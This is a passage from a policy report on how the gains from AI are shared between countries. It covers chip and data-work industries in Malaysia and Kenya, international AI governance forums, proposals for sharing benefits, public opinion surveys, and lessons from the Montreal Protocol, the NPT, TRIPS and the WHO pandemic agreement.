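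Comparisons within one country avoid part of this problem. Malaysia had the same geography and largely the same foreign companies before and after 2005, but chip design and wafer plants arrived mainly afterwards. Indonesia used the same policy on bauxite and nickel with very different results. Neither comparison is perfect, because Malaysia admitted foreign researchers at about the time it offered grants, and world demand for batteries was rising when Indonesia banned nickel exports.

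Faber's (2025) master's thesis at Delft, *Innovation System Evolution and Value Chain Positioning*, compares Malaysia with three economies that advanced further in the chip industry. Taiwan acquired foreign technology through a public research institute and specialised in manufacturing other companies' designs. South Korea backed a few family-owned conglomerates in memory chips. China spent tens of billions on design firms and factories and has a large industry, though it still trails at the frontier. Malaysia relied more heavily on foreign companies than any of the three. Faber warns that lessons from Malaysia may not apply to other countries or industries.

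Studies of many countries depend less on which cases are chosen, but they can't show who owned the factories or why a client left. The World Bank counted 34 countries out of 146 that moved up in value chains, which suggests that upgrading is possible but not normal. Foster-McGregor and Zhu report that income inequality between countries, weighted by population, has fallen a great deal since 1990, but hardly at all if China and India are left out. Most of the evidence that poorer countries catch up therefore comes from two very large countries with strong governments and huge home markets.

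India needed about thirty years to build its software industry, and Malaysia needed about fifty to produce SkyeChip. Kenya has had an annotation industry for less than twenty years, so it may be too early to say that the country is stuck in annotation work.

### Which policies worked

Grants for a particular step in the chain have the clearest record. Malaysia lost Hewlett-Packard's wafer work because it offered no grant, and gained several plants and design centres once it started paying grants. But it seldom set targets that a company had to meet to keep the money. AMRO says past master plans required multinationals to transfer skills and work with local suppliers. If so, the requirements had little effect, since Rasiah found only one Malaysian firm in his sample doing research after four decades.

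Training works best when it leads to a job that uses it. In 1989 companies in Penang asked the state government for help with a shared training centre, and it gave them a building at a nominal cost. The Penang Skills Development Centre became a model for national policy. Even so, one business group estimated that Penang was short of 50,000 engineers. Malaysia now wants to train 60,000, while its two chip-design parks house 407 engineers and a new semiconductor academy has trained around 850. Kenya has the opposite problem. Its annotation firms already employ graduates in jobs that don't use their degrees, so more training there would do little until better jobs are available.

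A government can be the first customer for local firms. India does a version of this by renting out chips at low prices, and Malaysia's economy minister has said that the country must develop a market for its own designs. But SkyeChip found customers abroad without such a market. Public purchasing probably matters more for products like Sarvam's, because a government needs services in languages that foreign labs treat as minor.

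A country can require joint ventures and technology transfers only if it has something foreign companies can't get elsewhere. China could make these demands because companies wanted access to its market, and Indonesia could ask nickel companies to build smelters because it had the ore. Kenya has no comparable bargaining power over AI labs. A smaller country may do better with a narrow product that is hard to make. Japan produces roughly 90 per cent of the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use to print circuits, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. AMRO thinks Malaysia could move into related products such as photographic plates, lenses and specialised chemicals, most of which it now imports.

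Labour rules have had mixed results. Malaysia attracted factories partly by weakening unions, while Kenyan workers won a 2024 court ruling that they could sue Meta in Kenya. Their success may have encouraged clients to leave, and a bill introduced in parliament that year would protect foreign clients from such suits. *Data Work in Egypt* notes that attempts to regulate gig work in the Middle East have largely overlooked data workers, and that Egypt misses the chance to tax what its data workers produce. Tubaro doubts that national rules on platform work can reach labour that companies can move abroad. Companies would find it harder to escape a rule on the buyer, like France's.

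Export limits work when buyers have no other supplier. When Indonesia banned bauxite exports, buyers bought from Guinea instead, but its nickel ban brought refineries to Indonesia. The Democratic Republic of Congo, the main producer of cobalt, suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and later replaced the suspension with quotas. The price more than doubled within the year, but most of the refining stayed in China. Export limits can raise prices quickly, but moving into refining also takes electricity, capital and buyers who are willing to wait for plants to be built.

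## Negotiations and opinion surveys on AI governance

Few governments can bargain with a resource like Indonesia's nickel or a market like China's. Many others hope to get a share of the gains from AI through international bodies. Governments have set up several such bodies since 2023, and how long they last may depend on which countries gain.

### What makes a governing body legitimate

In opinion research, an institution is legitimate if people believe it has the right to make rules, while in political philosophy it must actually have that right, whatever people believe. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane explain this difference in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) and argue that an international institution has the right to rule only if it respects basic human rights, does more good than the feasible alternatives, and keeps to its own procedures and goals. A well-run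 agency can meet these conditions and still lose the public's trust after a hostile campaign.

An institution's right to govern, and people's belief that it has that right, can each rest on fair procedure or on good results. Suppose ten rich countries set up an agency that stops companies from releasing a dangerous model. The result is good, but the other 183 members of the United Nations had no say in it. If all 193 members voted on every rule but never agreed, the procedure would be fair, but the dangerous model would still be released.

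Durability is how long states keep taking part in an arrangement and complying with it. Legitimacy can make an arrangement more durable, but a government may also stay because it receives money, or because it fears what a powerful neighbour would do if it left.

### Why unequal gains might weaken governance

Rules on AI impose costs even on countries that earn nothing from it. Suppose a group of governments wants a worldwide rule that delays the strongest models until they pass safety tests. One country would lose $200 million from the delay, and its government values the lower risk of accidents and attacks at $150 million. The government would refuse to sign unless the country received a share of AI revenue worth more than $50 million. If a rival group offered the country computing discounts worth $40 million for staying out, the share would have to exceed $90 million.

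This assumes that the rule fails without the country. If the rule works as well without it, the country gets the $150 million of safety without signing, so it would need more than $200 million to sign even without a rival offer. The governments whose participation matters least therefore have the strongest financial reason to stay out, and the group has the least reason to pay them.

Excluded governments could also withhold things AI companies need, such as ore, data or building sites. The World Bank doubts that this gives most of them much power. Ore exporters without refineries are in a weak position, as Guinea's history shows. Data in many developing countries are scattered across agencies and informal systems, and split between dozens or hundreds of languages. Governments also compete to host data centres, and India has promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047.

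Access to its customers gives a country more bargaining power, but even a large country can find that power hard to use. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine on Meta for breaking consumer and privacy laws. Meta then said it might withdraw from Nigeria, a country of more than 200 million people.

### How many states a limit on frontier AI needs

Some analysts reply that governing the most capable models, known as frontier AI, doesn't require most of these countries to take part. So few countries have leading labs or make advanced chips that an agreement between half a dozen governments could cap the largest training runs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips suit this kind of control because governments can count them, detect large clusters of them and deny them to particular users. A small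 group can also reach agreement more easily, and each member has more to lose if the agreement fails.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a similar case for talks between Washington and Beijing, since people could misuse a model from either country to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. In May 2026 the two countries' leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

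Falling costs weaken the argument over time. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years and that the computing needed to reach a given result in image classification has halved every nine months. If both rates applied to a model that cost $1 billion to train, matching it would cost about $79 million two years later and $6 million after four. The rates for language models are different, so these figures are only an illustration. Meanwhile, the richest developers use the same improvements to train still stronger models. A small club could therefore keep control of the newest abilities, but it could control any particular ability for only a few years.

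Wider access to computing power adds relatively few states to those needed to enforce a limit on AI. Only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI, and more than 150 have none. American and Chinese companies operate over 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, so the US and Chinese governments could enforce a limit in many host countries through these companies.

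Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the club, because no government can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A single lab near the frontier could undo a restriction that every other lab respected. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the small gap between Chinese open-weight models and American frontier models shocked Silicon Valley, according to CISS. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) cites reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models, although Chinese lab leaders said the government had not pressed them to stop releasing weights. If both countries ended open releases of their strongest models, the number of states that matter would fall again.

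The number also depends on what a rule is for:

| Rule | Whose agreement it needs | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on the largest training runs | The United States, China and the main chip-making economies | Cheaper training, smuggled chips |
| No open release of dangerous models | Every country with a lab near the frontier | One release |
| Prosecution of people who misuse models | Nearly every country with internet access | A country that shelters attackers |
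| Safety rules for consumer products | Each country, for its own market | Companies that leave small markets |

The case for a small club of countries is strong for a cap on AI training, at least for a few years, but weak for rules about how people use AI. The World Bank warns that without agreed minimum safeguards, poorer countries may drop their own to attract investment.

A club has a legitimacy problem even when it works. If it enforced a cap by restricting chip exports, countries with no part in the decision would bear some of the burden. The club could argue that it protects them too, but they would have to trust its judgment of how large the danger is.

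### What governments have asked for and obtained

Most countries have had no part in the main AI forums outside the United Nations. A UN advisory body looked at seven such initiatives, including the AI principles of the OECD and the G20. It found that seven rich countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 in Africa, belonged to none.

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States then hardened its position, demanding a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 and calling the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining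 the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Ukraine objected to one expert, whom Russia had nominated.

This does not fit the argument about unequal gains. The United States, which earns the most from AI, withheld its consent, while the countries that earn little were the keenest on a common forum. Two years earlier, the United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI. Its position changed after a new president took office, which suggests that domestic politics can end a leading country's support for an arrangement, however much that country gains.

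The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that spoke together with China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for financing, technology transfers, and permanent programmes to build skills and institutions. It described the UN as the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI, but proposed to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, money and technology.

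South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, called in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) for governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control how companies mine their data and benefit fairly from it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reports that its ambassador supported the UN as the main channel and stressed building capacity.

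Delegations disagreed about human rights. The Group of 77's statement, delivered by Uruguay, doesn't mention them, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay itself referred to them explicitly. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), which notes this difference, argues that universal access to AI is the one shared theme that could lead to commitments.

So far the Dialogue has produced a summary by its two chairs. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs saw agreement emerging on four points, including the need for sustained investment and the idea that no government can govern AI alone. The summary is not binding and contains no funding commitments. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027.

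A UN advisory body also proposed a Global Fund on AI in 2024 "to put a floor under the AI divide". The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, sorts countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable power and almost no experts to those that develop leading models. It finds that returns in the two lowest tiers are often too low to attract enough private investment. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Contributions to the fund would be voluntary. In July 2026 the South Centre was still calling for the fund to be set up.

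Outside the UN, governments have been quicker to found organisations and sign declarations than to commit money.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | 89 signatories | A non-binding declaration |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 founding members | A founding agreement and a headquarters in Shanghai |
| Pax Silica, launched by the United States in 2025 | 24 members by June 2026 | Declarations and joint projects on supply chains |
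| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | European and some other states | Binding duties on human rights, but no sharing of gains |

India's AI summit was the first in its series held in a developing country, and both the United States and China endorsed its declaration. A year earlier in Paris, the United States and Britain had refused to sign a similar text. The New Delhi declaration offers voluntary ways to share AI resources, so countries gave up little by signing it.

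The World AI Cooperation Organization is China's project. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. President Xi Jinping presented the organization as a response to the call of the Global South. The Asia Society describes it as an initiative for infrastructure and capacity that runs alongside the UN's work, and notes that no major Western democracy has joined.

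Pax Silica aims to secure supplies at every layer of the AI stack, from minerals to models. By June it had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI, according to the Indian news agency IANS (*PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, 2026). In November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a further declaration on protecting supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

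Only two of the 14 signatories the World Bank listed, India and the Philippines, are developing countries. The signatories tend to depend on the United States for defence and trade much more than it depends on them. The World Bank suggests that such dependence can influence a government's choice even without a threat, though it adds that some governments may simply want the investment.

Some countries with small gains from AI have joined a Chinese-led body, as the argument predicts. But Laos and Pakistan already had close ties with China, and no government has had to leave the UN process to join. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* presents American policy as the more selective of the two offers. Competition between the offers could help poorer countries, just as a second buyer helps an annotation company, but it could also leave them with conflicting rules and equipment that doesn't work together.

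Despite their rivalry, China and the United States have signed the same texts. In September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article, presents the statement as the start of an American response to the Shanghai organisation.

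### Proposals for sharing the gains

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues distinguish sharing the resources that go into AI, sharing access to finished models, and sharing money. The three differ in what they cost and who pays.

The Global Fund is the main proposal for sharing resources such as computing power. At the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which is less than Nvidia's revenue over three days. An equal split among the 118 countries outside the seven forums would give each about $25 million, enough to buy five of the racks of 72 Nvidia chips described earlier, with little left for electricity or engineers. Chips also lose most of their value within a few years, so the fund would need new money regularly. Much of that money would go back to the United States.

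Access to models is cheaper to give away. If a lab gave its $20-a-month plan to five million teachers and health workers in poor countries, the plans would cost $1.2 billion a year at full price. The lab would lose far less than that because it would pay only for the extra computing, and few of these people would have bought the plan. The lab could withdraw the offer, as with any closed model, but open weights are harder to combine with safety limits. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of fears about cyberattacks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A rule that kept such a model from most countries might be good for safety, but it would also keep the model's benefits from them.

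*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is the best-known proposal for sharing the money made from AI. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In the paper's illustration, a company pays nothing on annual profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

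World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the first threshold is $120 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing, because they make losses. If the clause also covered chip designers, Nvidia would owe money, because its annual profit, at the latest quarterly rate, exceeds the threshold by $141 billion. It would pay 1 per cent of that excess, or $1.4 billion a year, which is about $2 for each person in low-income countries. The clause would raise large sums only if a single company earned more than $1.2 trillion a year. The company's shareholders would bear the cost, and they might challenge the promise in court once the payments became large.

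O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of chips to keep outsiders from undercutting the rules. Sharing only with countries that follow the rules addresses the free-rider problem in the earlier example, because a country that stayed out would lose the benefits. Poorer governments could still object that a few rich states wrote the conditions. Royalties and taxes on AI services would let the receiving country set its own terms, but both have stalled or face opposition from the countries where the labs are based.

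### What people in different countries say

People in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of about 23,000 adults in 30 countries, the countries most positive about AI's effect on their economy over the next three to five years were all emerging economies, and the most negative were all advanced ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A University of Melbourne and KPMG study of about 48,000 people in 47 countries found that 57 per cent of respondents in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. About three quarters of all respondents wanted international rules on AI.

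A gap of 18 points is too large to be due to chance, since samples of 1,000 per country give an error of about three points each. It may partly reflect who answers online surveys. Ipsos says that its respondents in emerging economies are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. If 30 per cent of a country's adults were online, and 70 per cent of them trusted AI compared with 40 per cent of everyone else, an online survey would show 70 per cent trust when the true figure was 49 per cent.

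In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 28,000 adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI well. Across those countries, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own government, 53 per cent the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Of the three foreign powers, people therefore had the least trust in the two that matter most in a small club of countries governing AI. None of the 25 was a low-income country, so the survey doesn't cover opinion in the places with the least to gain.

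Surveys like these show what people believe but not why. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary the description each person reads, so differences in support must come from the description. The best-known experiments on international bodies are not about AI. Bechtel and Scheve, in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), showed pairs of invented climate agreements to 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. An agreement with 160 countries was more than ten percentage points more popular than one with 20. Higher costs for households reduced support even more, and people preferred agreements that divided costs by a recognisable principle of fairness.

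Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) ran experiments in four countries on different continents and found that both procedure and results affected people's opinions of international economic, climate and health bodies. Another experiment by Dellmuth and Tallberg, with almost 10,000 people in three countries, found that criticism from national governments and campaign groups affected opinions of an international body more than the body's own statements did, and that criticism had more effect than praise. If this holds for AI, the US government's objections could lower Americans' opinion of the UN panel however good its reports are.

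Voters in rich countries may accept some sharing with poorer countries. Gampfer, Bernauer and Kachi (2014) found that Americans and Germans were more willing to pay into a climate fund for poorer countries if donors and recipients decided together how to spend the money, and if other rich countries also paid. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch asked 8,000 people in four European countries and the United States about a global carbon price that would fund a basic income for everyone in the world. Three quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans supported it, even though they were told that the typical person in their country would lose money.

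No government has adopted the scheme, and the United States has left the Paris climate agreement. People can agree with a survey question without giving anything up, and few choose a candidate based on the funding of an international body. In Laos or Russia, voters have little influence on which organisations the government joins. Public opinion probably matters most for funding, because a minister can sign a declaration in New Delhi without consulting anyone, but parliament has to approve each yearly payment into an AI fund.

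## Earlier treaties that shared gains

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires governments to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries have paid into its fund for developing countries since 1991, and every country has joined the treaty. Governments have also offered poorer states technology, market access or a share of vaccines to bring them into agreements on nuclear weapons, patents and pandemics. High membership doesn't prove that such an offer worked, because a state might have joined without it or for fear of losing something else.

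### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1987 developing countries used few of them but expected to use many more. If these countries joined the treaty, they would have to pay to refit factories, yet other countries' cuts would protect the ozone layer over them even if they stayed out.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 rich countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra cost of switching to other chemicals. To push other countries to join, the treaty also required members to stop trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with non-members.

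An invented example shows how the fund and the trade ban work together. Suppose switching would cost a country $50 million and its own cuts would bring it $10 million in benefits, so joining would cost it a net $40 million. Staying out would cost it $60 million if members accounted for all trade in CFCs and related products, and proportionally less if their share were smaller. Without a fund, the country joins only when members account for more than two thirds of that trade. If the fund pays it $30 million, it joins when they account for more than a sixth. Payment therefore matters most at the start, when few countries have joined and the trade ban does little harm to those outside.

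*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) uses the dates on which governments ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate how they influenced each other's decisions to join. It models joining as a game played over many periods. Each new member can make joining more attractive to the rest, for example when members ban trade with non-members, or less attractive, because the rest can benefit from the treaty without joining.

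China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol in 1987, although its text already restricted trade with non-members. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after donors had offered $160 million for the first three years of the Multilateral Fund and another $80 million if both countries joined. Taiwan can't join UN treaties and gets nothing from the Fund, but it phased out CFCs so that members would keep trading with it.

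Donors pledged the Multilateral Fund $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025 to help developing countries remove CFCs, and $3.90 billion of it had reached projects, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. That $3.90 billion is an average of about $27 million for each of the 144 countries the Fund has helped. Countries that used very small amounts of CFCs received only $350 million of the $4.49 billion approved. Because the Fund paid for removing CFCs, most of the money went to the countries that had the most to remove, not to the poorest.

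Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Cheating has been possible but hard to hide. After 2012, air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected new emissions of a banned CFC from eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. Members are now trying to explain why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas, than their reported emissions can account for.

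*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis of the Montreal Protocol, argues that developing countries could have bargained for larger payments, and that their ten-year grace period makes the agreement less stable. A government could spend those years expanding an industry that it would then have to close.

The Fund's budget has recently shrunk. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. Technical experts had estimated a need of between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). The previous three-year package was just under $1 billion, as IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reported. The Secretariat calls the new sum adequate.

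The United States has supplied about a quarter of the Fund's money. *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (Schonhardt, 2025) reports that President Trump proposed cutting this contribution, but that the United States was unlikely to leave the treaty because doing so could hurt American companies. Some of those companies had been developing and patenting replacement chemicals since before the treaty, so they stood to gain from a worldwide switch, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*. The Paris climate agreement had no comparable support from American industry, and the United States left it in January 2026.

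### What studies of many treaties find

Governments were more likely to join an environmental treaty if it included a fund, based on 154 countries' decisions on 178 treaties between 1950 and 2011. This holds after allowing for differences such as income, pollution and the treaty's subject. Countries were also more likely to join if contributions were voluntary and if only some members could draw on the money. Voluntary contributions attract donors because they require little commitment, but they may also leave the fund short of money. The pattern doesn't prove that funds cause participation, because negotiators may add funds to treaties that governments already want.

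The evidence on trade is similar. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, find that countries that opened up their trade ratified amendments to the Montreal Protocol faster. This is also an association and may not be causal, since governments that favour trade agreements may be more willing to join treaties in general.

Joining a treaty is only useful if members then change what they do. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* tests this by comparing members' emissions with a weighted average of non-members' emissions. It finds no effect of the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement, but a sharp fall in emissions of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs, among countries that joined the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Its explanation is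 that members of the Montreal Protocol can deny something valuable to a country that cheats, whereas a stable climate benefits every country, including those that cheat.

The explanation is plausible, but the Kigali result is weak evidence for it. Members don't have to stop trading HFCs with outsiders until 2033, so the cuts so far can't be a response to lost trade, though some companies may have acted ahead of the ban. The Fund's money and the availability of substitutes could also explain the cuts. By October 2026 the Fund had approved $174.5 million for plans in 91 countries, and almost all members had met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

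### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Only India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Sudan are outside the treaty, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years*. North Korea is the only member to have announced that it was leaving, in 2003.

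The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spends roughly €100 million a year on technical cooperation, much of it on medicine and farming, but exporting countries have withheld the most valuable nuclear technology. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters then formed a group that restricts sales of equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. In 2008 the group agreed to allow sales of reactors and fuel to India, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This decision reduced the advantage of belonging to the treaty.

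Peaceful nuclear assistance can also make it easier for a country to break its promise not to build weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that had received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Some may have asked for the assistance because they were already considering a bomb.

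In several cases, threats did more than the offer of nuclear technology to keep countries from pursuing a bomb. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 under American pressure. It was also buying a French plant that could separate plutonium, but cancelled the purchase in 1976 after the United States threatened to withhold reactor loans and put the alliance in doubt. Such pressure depends on a powerful ally, so it can't explain why most members have stayed in the treaty. Many of them never wanted a bomb and welcomed a rule that barred their neighbours from building one.

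Members have stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) while agreeing on little else. Their 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the main cause was a dispute over Iran's compliance, and that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on improving the review process. Members still expressed general support for the treaty, including its promise of peaceful nuclear technology.

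### Patents and medicines

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) took effect in 1995 and obliges members to grant 20-year patents, including on medicines. Many developing countries had previously let local factories copy foreign drugs. They accepted TRIPS because it came in a package with access to rich countries' markets for goods such as textiles. Countries that refused also risked American tariffs like those of 1988, when the United States imposed 100 per cent tariffs on some Brazilian exports in a dispute over drug patents.

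Patents mainly moved money towards rich countries. The World Bank estimated in 2002 that full application of TRIPS would raise the United States' net income from patents by about $19 billion a year. In return, rich countries had to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the least developed members. In 2008, Suerie Moon reviewed the rich countries' reports to the WTO and found that only about a fifth of the programmes listed did this.

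Anger over the price of HIV drugs led to the Doha declaration of 2001, which confirmed that a government may license a local company to make a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent. That didn't help countries without drug factories, so in 2003 WTO members also allowed exports under such licences. Only Rwanda has used this route, buying HIV drugs that the Canadian company Apotex shipped in 2008 and 2009. The cost of a year's HIV treatment fell from over $10,000 in 2000 to around $100 mainly because of Indian manufacturers, who could copy new drugs freely until 2005. The declaration helped by making governments less afraid of trade reprisals when they bought the copies.

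No country has left the WTO, and none can leave TRIPS without giving up its WTO market access. That access kept governments in an agreement many disliked, and they used their membership to renegotiate it. The least developed countries don't have to enforce drug patents until 2033.

### Pathogens and vaccines

Rich countries want samples and genetic sequences of dangerous new pathogens quickly, and poorer countries want the vaccines that companies develop from them. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2007, after an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that few Indonesians could afford. Under a framework that WHO members adopted in 2011, flu vaccine makers sign contracts promising a share of their pandemic production and pay half the cost of the WHO's flu laboratories. Companies accept this because they need new samples from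 those laboratories for each season's vaccine.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, would extend the idea to other diseases. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their output available to the WHO, at least half of it free.

Governments have yet to settle how this would work. They can't sign the agreement until they adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, according to PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas. Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that in May 2026 governments gave themselves another year to finish it. African governments want countries to keep control of their samples and raw data, and want users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union prefers to link existing laboratories and databases, and warns that strict contracts from the earliest stages would slow research.

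In September, nearly every regional bloc was still demanding contracts above all else (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The annex was unfinished when talks ended on 13 November, and governments now aim to adopt it in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026, so contracts with companies may matter more than promises from governments.

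In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing note for the negotiators, Love (2026) doubts that control over samples gives poorer countries much power. A company can often get the same pathogen from another country, and it may be technically impossible to prove which sequence it used. Love proposes that governments impose the obligation to share benefits when a company applies to sell its vaccine.

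### How far the comparisons fit AI

A country that supplies training data has the same problem as one that supplies virus samples. Other countries have similar data, and it is usually hard to prove from a finished model whose data the developer used.

| Agreement | Who could undo it | Can others check compliance? | Is the shared benefit cheap to copy? | Who holds the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
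| Montreal Protocol | Any country with a chemical industry | Yes, with air samples | No: refitted factories | Donor governments; firms with patents on substitutes |
| NPT | A few dozen states with nuclear skills | Partly, through inspections | Know-how yes, reactors and fuel no | Governments and a few suppliers |
| TRIPS | Countries with drug factories | Yes for laws, less so for enforcement | Market access no, many medicines yes | Governments for markets; drug companies for medicines |
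| Pandemic Agreement | Any country that withholds samples, or any large vaccine maker | Hardly, for genetic sequences | Sequences yes, vaccines less so | Companies hold vaccines |
| Cap on the largest AI training runs | A few states now, more as training gets cheaper | Partly, by tracking chips and data centres | Open weights yes, chips and hosted access no | Private labs and chip companies |

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that payments can persuade countries to join a treaty, but those payments covered the cost of complying. A poor country such as Malawi would spend almost nothing to comply with a rule on frontier AI, so a fund that covered only compliance costs would give it little and pay mostly countries with labs, chip plants or large data centres. Donors who wanted to help poor countries would need another reason to pay them.

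Compliance would also be harder to verify. Monitoring stations in other countries can detect CFCs from a secret factory, but a training run leaves no such trace. Inspectors can count chips in a known data centre, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium, but they cannot tell from a count whether the chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model.

Sharing can keep a country in an agreement only if others can stop sharing. They could cut off access to a hosted model or refuse to replace worn-out chips, but a government that had downloaded a model's weights could leave the agreement and keep the weights. A country could also use shared chips to build what the agreement forbids, which is the risk Fuhrmann found with reactors.

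The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, which resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. But Taiwan could keep its trade by meeting rules that many governments had agreed on, whereas Washington sets the chip rules alone and can change them. The threat of losing access to chips is also weakest against China, whose participation matters most, because China can make its own chips. No other country could easily use such a threat against the United States.

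Governments can't share AI models that belong to private companies unless they buy access or make the companies provide it. The flu framework shows that an international body can sign contracts directly with companies, even if their home government doesn't take part. Love's proposal might work for AI too, because a government could require labs to offer schools and clinics cheaper access as a condition of selling in its market. A country acting alone would risk losing the service, as even Nigeria found when Meta threatened to leave, so governments would probably have to set the condition together.
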